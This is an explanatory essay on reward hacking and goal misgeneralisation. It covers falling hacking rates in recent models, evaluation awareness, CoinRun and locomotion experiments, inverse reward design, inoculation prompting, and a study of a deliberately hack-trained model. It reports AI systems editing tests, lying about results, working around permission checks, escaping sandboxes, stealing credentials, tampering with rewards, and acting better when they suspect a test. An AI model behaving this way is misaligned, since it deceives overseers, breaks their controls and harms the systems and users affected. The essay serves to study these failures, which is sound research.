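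In Gui's test, more models searched for the answer on hard tasks, and the two tasks on which no model searched were among the easiest, such as correcting a malformed email address. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. These results are compatible because a model that can solve an easy problem has no reason to search for the answer, but when no honest solution exists, an easy task is also easier to cheat on. Greater ability could therefore reduce hacking on today's tasks, but users could move on to harder ones where models get stuck again.

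### Whether falling rates mean better aims

Several recent models have lower measured rates of reward hacking than their predecessors. According to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt against hacking reduced the rates to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview hacked 13.3% of the time and Opus 4.6 24%. With the same prompt, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose to 31.6%.

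Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model "successfully cheats" in training environments at or near the lowest rates of any recent model. Its rate of using leaked answers in coding tasks without telling the user was much lower than Opus 5's, but about the same as that of models released before Opus 5.

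Successful cheating becomes less frequent when a model tries less often or when engineers remove the opportunities. Gui's test separates these two causes for Opus 4.8, because the environment was equally sealed for every model and most of them searched anyway. The difference must therefore come from Opus 4.8 itself. It might have a better goal, or it might have learned to avoid those particular searches. A model might also behave better because it suspects it is being tested.

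peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a tentative experiment on that last possibility. It used a honeypot, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts, and its successor Fable 5.2 in 34%. Then peralice added one line to the start of the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely moved, to 53%, but Fable 5.2's fell to 7%.

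The line may simply have told the model what its user cared about, as the strict prompts in ImpossibleBench did. But if Fable 5.2 sometimes suspects a test without being told, even the 34% understates what it would do elsewhere. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic looked inside its newest model, Mythos 5.2, during behavioural audits. In 43% of the records, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema points out that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

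On a wider benchmark still in development, peralice found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments and averaged a cheating rate of about 10%, compared with roughly 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. When the grader flagged cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that peralice first suspected the grader was faulty. Peralice then checked the code and found that the model had lied about the numbers in its solutions. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary coding task that was not a honeypot. Overall, peralice judged that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

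Lower exploitation rates probably mean that models take obvious shortcuts somewhat less often. They are much weaker evidence that the models have better aims, because a model that has learned which shortcuts people look for could produce the same rates. A more informative test would compare attempted exploits, including failed ones, in tasks that the model has no reason to regard as tests.

### Whether usefulness forces a fix

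Developers have a commercial reason to reduce reward hacking, whatever they think about safety. A coding assistant that edits the tests instead of fixing the code leaves its customer's software broken, and the customer will eventually notice. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues argue that gaming also makes it harder to teach models abilities that are hard to verify. On this argument, which a reader also put to Byrnes, companies cannot get much further without solving the problem.

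The decline within the Claude family fits this view, as does Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or permission checks to finish the user's task. At ten million outputs a day, however, that rate could still mean up to a thousand cases, and monitoring detects only recognisable ones. Anthropic admits that outside evaluators, rather than its internal tests, caught some recent incidents, including one in which the model read files outside its permitted area.

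Developers don't have to remove all hacking to make a model worth paying for. OpenAI was already selling o3 when METR reported its cheating. Commercial pressure is also strongest against hacks that customers can detect. Customers will complain about deleted tests, but they may never learn that a model misreported a figure in a solution that seems to work. Byrnes's objection to penalties for lying applies here too.

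Developers also tend to fix faulty rewards after a model has already trained on them. During the training of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and related hacking appeared in environments that had not rewarded it. Anthropic then audited every environment of that kind and removed the faulty ones from later training runs, but Mythos 5.1 had already trained in them.

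## Whether varied training tasks can replace a precise reward

Developers often fix a faulty reward only after a model has trained on it, as Anthropic did with its computer-use environments. Training on many different tasks might avoid this problem, because no single reward would have to be right if the errors cancelled out and left behaviour close to what the designers wanted.

Varied training tasks do much more to narrow the gap between the reward and the agent's aim than the gap between the designer's intent and the reward. They can separate the rewarded goal from other aims that happen to earn the same reward. But they give the agent no sign that the rewarded goal was itself a mistake, and if many tasks share the mistake, the agent learns it more thoroughly.

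### Running over rough ground

The strongest case for varied training tasks comes from simulated bodies learning to move. Engineers usually tune the reward for walking by hand, and small changes to it can produce strange results. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) focused on varying the terrain instead. Their premise was that rich behaviour will emerge from simple rewards if the environment is rich and diverse enough. This is close to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which one of them, David Silver, helped to propose four years later.

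They used a two-legged walker that moved only forwards, backwards, up and down, a four-legged body, and a humanoid. Each attempt took place on a newly generated course with obstacles such as hurdles, gaps, walls or platforms. The four-legged body's reward at each moment was

r = v + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²

Here v is forward speed, n runs from 1 when the body is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and ‖u‖² measures the effort in its joints. If the body runs upright at 2 metres per second with ‖u‖² equal to 4, it earns 2 + 0.05 − 0.04 = 2.01, nearly all of it for speed. The formula has no term for obstacles, but the body still learned to jump gaps, steer around walls, and distinguish obstacles it had to climb from those it could avoid. The two-legged walker learned to crouch under platforms and clear hurdles nearly as tall as itself.

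Heess and colleagues suggest two reasons why variety helps. The first is that easy obstacles prepare an agent for hard ones, since a beginner that meets only tall hurdles will almost never clear one by chance. Walkers improved faster on courses where the hurdles got gradually taller. The second is that variety discourages tricks that work in one setting and fail in others. In some cases, agents trained on hurdles coped better with slopes, rubble and changes in friction than agents trained on flat ground.

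The rewards were slightly more complex than they sound. The walker lost points whenever its torso was not 1.2 metres above its feet, so the designers in effect specified how it should stand. The humanoid's formula capped the reward for speed, penalised effort and straying from the middle of the track, and added a small bonus for each moment it stayed up. But each body kept the same reward on every course, so the terrain explains the jumping and crouching.

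The humanoid tended to exploit looseness in the task or get stuck in poor habits, which led to gaits that Heess and colleagues call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". Results varied a lot between runs with the same settings. Each terrain also produced several humanoids that performed well and looked good, but Heess and colleagues do not claim that variety is enough.

Varied training tasks discourage a behaviour only if that behaviour lowers the reward on at least one task. If flailing its arms does not slow the humanoid down on any course, more courses will not teach it to keep them still. The designers directly rewarded the forward progress they wanted, so variety only had to replace the smaller rewards for jumping, crouching and turning. XLand's games were far more varied, but they also had exact rewards.

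### Moving the coin

A correct reward can still produce the wrong aim, as with the agent that ran past the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The agent trained on CoinRun, a video game that gave 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. The training was already varied, because the game generated endless levels with different layouts and obstacles, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

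Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from a loss of ability. An agent that falls into a pit has failed to play the game, while one that clears every pit and runs past the coin seems to be pursuing something else. To make this exact, they compare two explanations of an agent's path, τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The method compares two probabilities for the path an agent took. The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal R, averaged over possible goals. The second is its probability if the agent is following some fixed rule d with no goal. The weights η are how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward and the first probability is larger. In a small grid world, the path of an agent that went to the goal's old position had a probability of about e⁻¹⁴ if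 it was pursuing a goal and e⁻³⁰ if it was following a fixed rule. For an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck, the probabilities were e⁻⁷² and e⁻⁶⁹, so the method correctly classed it as having no goal. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agent much better at pursuing the coin, and larger shares helped more.

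This is surprising because the wrong aim costs so little. An agent that always goes right still collects the coin in the other 98% of levels. Even if it misses every coin that has moved, its average score is

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.8

so it loses at most 2% of the reward. The true loss is smaller, because an agent running right sometimes hits the coin by accident. A rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), put the accidental rate at 55.5% of levels with randomly placed coins, which makes the loss 0.02 × 0.445, or about 0.9%. But the rerun used 100,000 training levels, and 2% of that is 2,000 levels in which running past the coin earns nothing.

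More generally,

reward lost in training ≤ p × maximum reward

where p is the share of training situations in which the two aims lead to different behaviour. If p is one in a million, training will hardly correct the agent. The formula does not limit the loss after training, either. In a test where every coin is in a random place, p is 1, and an agent whose mistake cost 2% in training could lose nearly everything.

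Success rates can hide the problem. In the rerun, an agent trained without any moved coins still collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but that is less than four percentage points better than an agent would do by ignoring the coin.

The amount of variety needed differs between tasks. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level could then find coins anywhere, so training does not have to cover every case. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese in larger and larger regions around the top right corner, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

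Training also has to vary the right feature. Another mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Varying the line's position had not taught it whether colour or shape mattered. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

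The experimenters knew which rival aims to test because they had built them into the games, but designers of a rich environment may not think of the rival aims in theirs. Langosco and colleagues note that complex environments are full of proxies and subgoals, many easier to learn than the real goal. A richer environment therefore adds rival aims as well as situations that could distinguish them from the real goal.

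An agent also does not necessarily have a single aim. One component of the coin agent chose actions and another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, but when the experimenters let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there. This matters for Byrnes's argument about agents that judge plans by a learned estimate, because an agent's present behaviour may be a poor guide to what its estimates favour.

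### When every task repeats the mistake

In CoinRun, the 2% of levels that separated two aims gave more reward for the right one, which corrected the coin agent. When the reward itself is wrong, the same kind of variation rewards the wrong aim. The kitchen robot scored 8 for washing dishes and 9 for hiding them. If it can hide dishes in 2% of its training kitchens, a robot that always washes them scores on average 0.02 points less per kitchen than one that hides them whenever it can. If it can hide them in every kitchen, the gap is a full point.

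Training in varied kitchens would also make the robot better at hiding mess. A robot trained in one kitchen might learn to use a particular cupboard, which wouldn't work in the next house. If it trains in a thousand kitchens, it does best by learning to work out where each inspector will not look. Variety removes tricks that depend on one setting, as Heess and colleagues hoped, but it doesn't remove tricks that work in every setting.

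Designers might hope that different tasks will have different flaws, so that the mistakes cancel out. That depends on whether the agent can tell the tasks apart. Suppose one inspector in ten is careless. Hiding dishes scores 9 with careless inspectors and 3 with the others, who find the plates. A robot that has to treat every inspector alike gets 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6 for hiding and 8 for washing, so it washes. A robot that can recognise the careless ones hides dishes from them and washes for the rest:

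0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.1

So a more capable robot benefits less from the averaging. The language models that manipulated only the 2% of simulated users who were open to it had learned this kind of policy.

Many reward flaws will be the same across tasks because the same people write the rewards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a designer who thinks walking is the way to good health may reward step counts in every fitness task, and adding more fitness tasks repeats that belief.

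### Treating the reward as evidence

Variety can do more for an agent that does not take its reward literally. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward a designer writes as a clue to the true one. Designers usually settle on a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind, so it is good evidence about those environments and weak evidence about others. The agent works out how probable each candidate for the true reward is:

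P(true | written) ∝ P(written | true) × P(true)

P(true) is how plausible the candidate reward was to begin with. P(written | true) is high if the written reward would produce behaviour that scores well under the candidate in the training environment. The agent then avoids situations where the remaining candidates give very different rewards.

Suppose designers test a delivery robot in finished offices and then send it to a building site with a patch of wet cement. Their reward has no penalty for cement, and the robot loses 2 points by going round it, so a robot that follows the reward literally walks through. A robot using inverse reward design initially assigns equal probability to walking through cement being harmless and to it being as bad as losing 10 points. The test offices had no wet cement, so the designers would have written the same reward in either case, and the probabilities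 stay equal. The expected loss from crossing is 5 points, which is more than 2, so the robot goes round.

If the offices had contained wet cement, designers who minded footprints would probably have noticed them and added a penalty. Suppose these designers would have left the penalty out only 5% of the time, while designers who did not mind would have left it out 95% of the time. If the reward has no penalty, the chance that footprints matter is then 5%, the expected loss from crossing is 0.5, and the robot can reasonably cross. More varied tests therefore give the robot better reason to take the reward literally.

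*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by letting designers write a separate reward for each environment. The method then combines these rewards as evidence about one true reward. This reduced the designers' work and improved overall performance, presumably because it is easier to write a reward for one environment than for all of them at once.

Both methods assume that designers tend to choose a proxy if it leads to truly good behaviour in training, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states. This assumption fails when designers misjudge the behaviour they see. If nobody opened the cupboard, the robot would take the designers' satisfaction as evidence that they do not mind hidden plates. The true reward must also be among the candidates the agent considers, which is hard to ensure for something as complicated as a household's preferences.

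Other work infers the reward from behaviour instead of writing it by hand. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote the reward-is-enough paper, distinguish two reasons why the same behaviour can fit several rewards. Some rewards differ only superficially. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what an agent should do. Other rewards are truly different but can lead to the same behaviour in every environment observed so far, as collecting the coin and going right did.

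More environments can remove the second kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who is free to choose them needs a number that grows only in proportion to

log(d/ε)

where d is the number of situations whose reward is unknown and ε is the error the observer will accept. The number is small because a well-chosen environment acts like a good question in a guessing game, one that halves the range of possible answers. With 1,000 situations and an accepted error of 0.01, the logarithm to base 2 is about 17, and doubling the number of situations adds only 1. In a simple maze, their algorithm clearly outperformed methods that observed a single environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) pursues the same idea across a series of tasks, with the aim of generalising to new ones.

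Designers could use such methods to learn what people want, but people often act against their own goals. They could also use them to check what a trained agent is aiming for, unless it behaves differently when it suspects a test. The observer has to choose the environments well, since a thousand levels with the coin on the right would reveal no more than ten such levels.

### Whether agents learn to want reward

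So far, the reward has been described as a goal that an agent might or might not learn. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejected this view in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward shapes an agent without being what the agent pursues. The essay was a response to the common expectation that capable agents would seize control of their own rewards.

The simplest kind of policy-gradient training shows what he means. After each attempt, the training program changes the agent's settings, θ, by

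Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action that the agent took, R is the return and α sets the size of the change. The gradient, ∇, is the direction that would make the action more likely. Reward appears only as a multiplier that decides how strongly the program reinforces what the agent just did. The agent need not observe it, or have any idea that it exists.

Suppose a person presses a button to reinforce a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. On Turner's account, the presses strengthen whatever produced that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Like the kitchen robot that has come to like clean kitchens, this robot would have no particular reason to press the button itself, even once it understood what the button did. It could also foresee that rewarding itself for pressing buttons would turn it into a robot that leaves the rubbish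 on the floor.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high scores need not produce agents that want high scores, since evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. Selection also favours everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in a room, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for earning reward.

Turner is not persuaded by theorems that guarantee an agent will find the best policy, because they assume the agent tries every option often enough. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. He adds that designers can keep the reward button away from an agent until it understands what pressing the button would do.

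Turner's argument has limits. He added a note in 2023 that it concerns policy-gradient methods in which the agent does not plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online forum question, cites the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, searches ahead for the moves that lead to the best results according to its learned estimates, and it is hard to describe this without saying that it aims at winning. Turner also left open what happens when training begins with a language model. Such a model has already read about rewards and graders, so it can have thoughts about them from the start, which training can then reinforce.

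Turner's most important concession about variety is that broad training may reinforce thinking about reward more widely than any task-specific habit. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, training reinforces its maze-solving habits only in mazes and its poetic habits only in poems. Thinking about what earns reward helps with both, so it may be reinforced everywhere. But Turner points out that training equally favours agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

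Moving the coin meant "go right" was no longer a useful aim, which left "get the coin". But adding mazes, sonnets and coding problems rules out "get the coin" as well, and one of the few aims that still fits every task is "do whatever scores well". That aim would be harmless if every score measured exactly what the designers wanted. If some scores don't, the varied training may have taught the agent to look for flaws in the scoring.

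### Evidence that models attend to the grader

In Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether training has this effect. They took checkpoints, or saved copies, of an OpenAI model at several stages of reinforcement learning. They then trained two versions of each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one version, the documents said that the grader prefers a certain coding style and the developer prefers its opposite. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

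grader gap = rate of the style in version 1 − rate of the style in version 2

If the model uses the style 70% of the time when the grader likes it and 30% when the developer does, the gap is 40 points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap near zero. It matters that the grader and developer disagree, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might treat it as its users' preference too.

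The gap grew during training. Differences between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader, such as the user and the developer, were much smaller and changed less. The model's honesty also came to depend on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise its supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it needed the tool. Its beliefs about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise at a late checkpoint than at an early one.

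These results count against a strong reading of Turner's essay, but they do not refute it. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect some other aim. The checkpoints also had not received safety training. The experiment did not compare broad and narrow training, so it cannot show whether variety caused the trend. It does show that a model can become more sensitive to its grader during reinforcement learning.

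### How hacking spreads to other conduct

If training on flawed tasks teaches models a general habit of reward hacking, they should begin to hack tasks they have never seen. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* lists this generalization as one of three ways a model might come to hack a task. A model might also copy human examples of the hack, or find it by accident during training and earn reward for it.

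*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for studying how reward hacking starts. A model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file with its answer and the file that checks it. The training reward is 1 if the check passes. The true reward, which the model never receives, is 1 only if the arithmetic is right. The model is hacking when it passes the check with wrong arithmetic.

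Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models directly on this flawed reward. Only two learned to hack, and the others got better at arithmetic. The team then repeated the training, but first gave the models about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. They had kept every example that passed the check, as developers commonly do, so about 1.2% of the examples were hacks. After this, several models that had not hacked before began to do so. Two of them hacked more than 96% of the time, while one of similar size still did not hack. The hacking also carried over to ordinary programming benchmarks.

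One CoinRun agent learned the right aim when 2% of its levels had a moved coin and a correct reward, whereas other agents learned the wrong aim when 1.2% of their examples were bad. In both cases, further training on the reward strengthened that early tendency, so the result depended on whether the reward favoured the good behaviour.

Training a model on minor reward hacks can lead it to more serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks that differ in how much harm a hack would do and whether anyone is watching. Training a model to hack the minor-harm tasks greatly increased successful hacking on tasks where the harm was serious.

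Reward hacking does not always spread widely from the training tasks to others. *It's Just a Small Weapon* also trained its model in the hackable coding environments without any character training, and the hacking rate on one set of impossible puzzles rose from 3% to 38%. Hacking rose only slightly on School of Reward Hacks, though the model had already hacked those tasks often before this training. That 2025 set consists of short written tasks with exploitable marking schemes, such as a thank-you note that earns points for words like "grateful".

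In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack coding environments used in its real training went on to behave badly in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They taught the models about three hacks, either in the prompt or through about 70,000 invented documents, and then trained them on programming problems where the hacks worked.

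All four models learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, even though it told them not to use them. With documents alone, only two did. Other misconduct varied between tests and runs. In one run, a model framed a colleague in 65% of tests designed to tempt it, but it averaged 12.8% across all the misconduct tests, and other runs averaged about 4% to 6%. Two of the models already misbehaved more after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so the hacking cannot explain all of the change. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the spread from hacking to other misconduct is real but inconsistent, at least in models of this size.

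### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

Inoculation prompting, one proposed remedy, keeps the flawed reward but changes what the model learns from it by telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives an example prompt that asks the model to hack because this will help the developers understand their environments, and adds that hacking "is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

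*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the idea as breaking a link between the training reward and later behaviour. A model that hacks against its instructions may learn to ignore instructions, but if it has permission, it can learn to hack only when asked, and it won't be asked to once it is in use.

Several results support this. In Anthropic's study, models given permission to hack still learned to hack, but they developed less of the other misconduct. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a small model on coding answers that were all hacks, paired with instructions to care only about passing the given tests. With two of the four instructions tried, the model later did better than before training, probably because it could still learn correct syntax from the bad answers. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse.

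The effect has been unreliable. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts, ranging from a request to hack to a warning that only dangerous AIs hack. Their model learned to hack under all of them, soonest when they asked it to, and permission did not clearly reduce the spread of other misconduct. *It's Just a Small Weapon* also cites 2026 work in which documents presenting hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misconduct once a model had learned to hack. Permission may limit how broadly a model generalizes from a bad reward, but it does not make the model better at the intended task.

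### Eighty flawed environments

The closest test of varied tasks with wrong rewards came in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 real training environments they knew to be hackable, to see what might have happened if the company had put less effort into preventing hacks.

The model also misbehaved outside those 80 tasks. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its isolated environment, stole login details, and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, even after describing the systems as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function. To satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making biological weapons. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. The model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly.

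The model's behaviour looked good wherever there was no obvious grader or no way for misconduct to earn a high score. Qi and colleagues describe it as seeking reward within each task, and found no sign that it tried to seek reward beyond the task, preserve itself or sabotage research. One would expect this aim from training on varied, flawed tasks whose main common feature is a score, and it is closer to wanting reward than Turner predicted in his essay. However, he had set aside the case of models that begin as language models, as this one did.

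The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about the effect of task variety. Qi and colleagues chose the environments because they were hackable, so the proportion of flawed tasks was much higher than in normal training. They also did not report a comparison with a model trained on only a few hackable environments, which would have shown how much the number and variety of tasks contributed.

The model, called Hacker-Opus, was also hard to catch with ordinary behavioural tests, because most of them have no visible grader. Varied testing has the same weakness as varied training, since even a thousand tests would miss the model's aim of pleasing a grader if none of them had a visible one.

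For now, developers rely on finding and repairing flawed tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic reviewed the incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It found no single cause, but the biased reasoning behind the incidents had become less common in its newer models. Anthropic suspects this is because it updated its training environments, and it offers some evidence for this.
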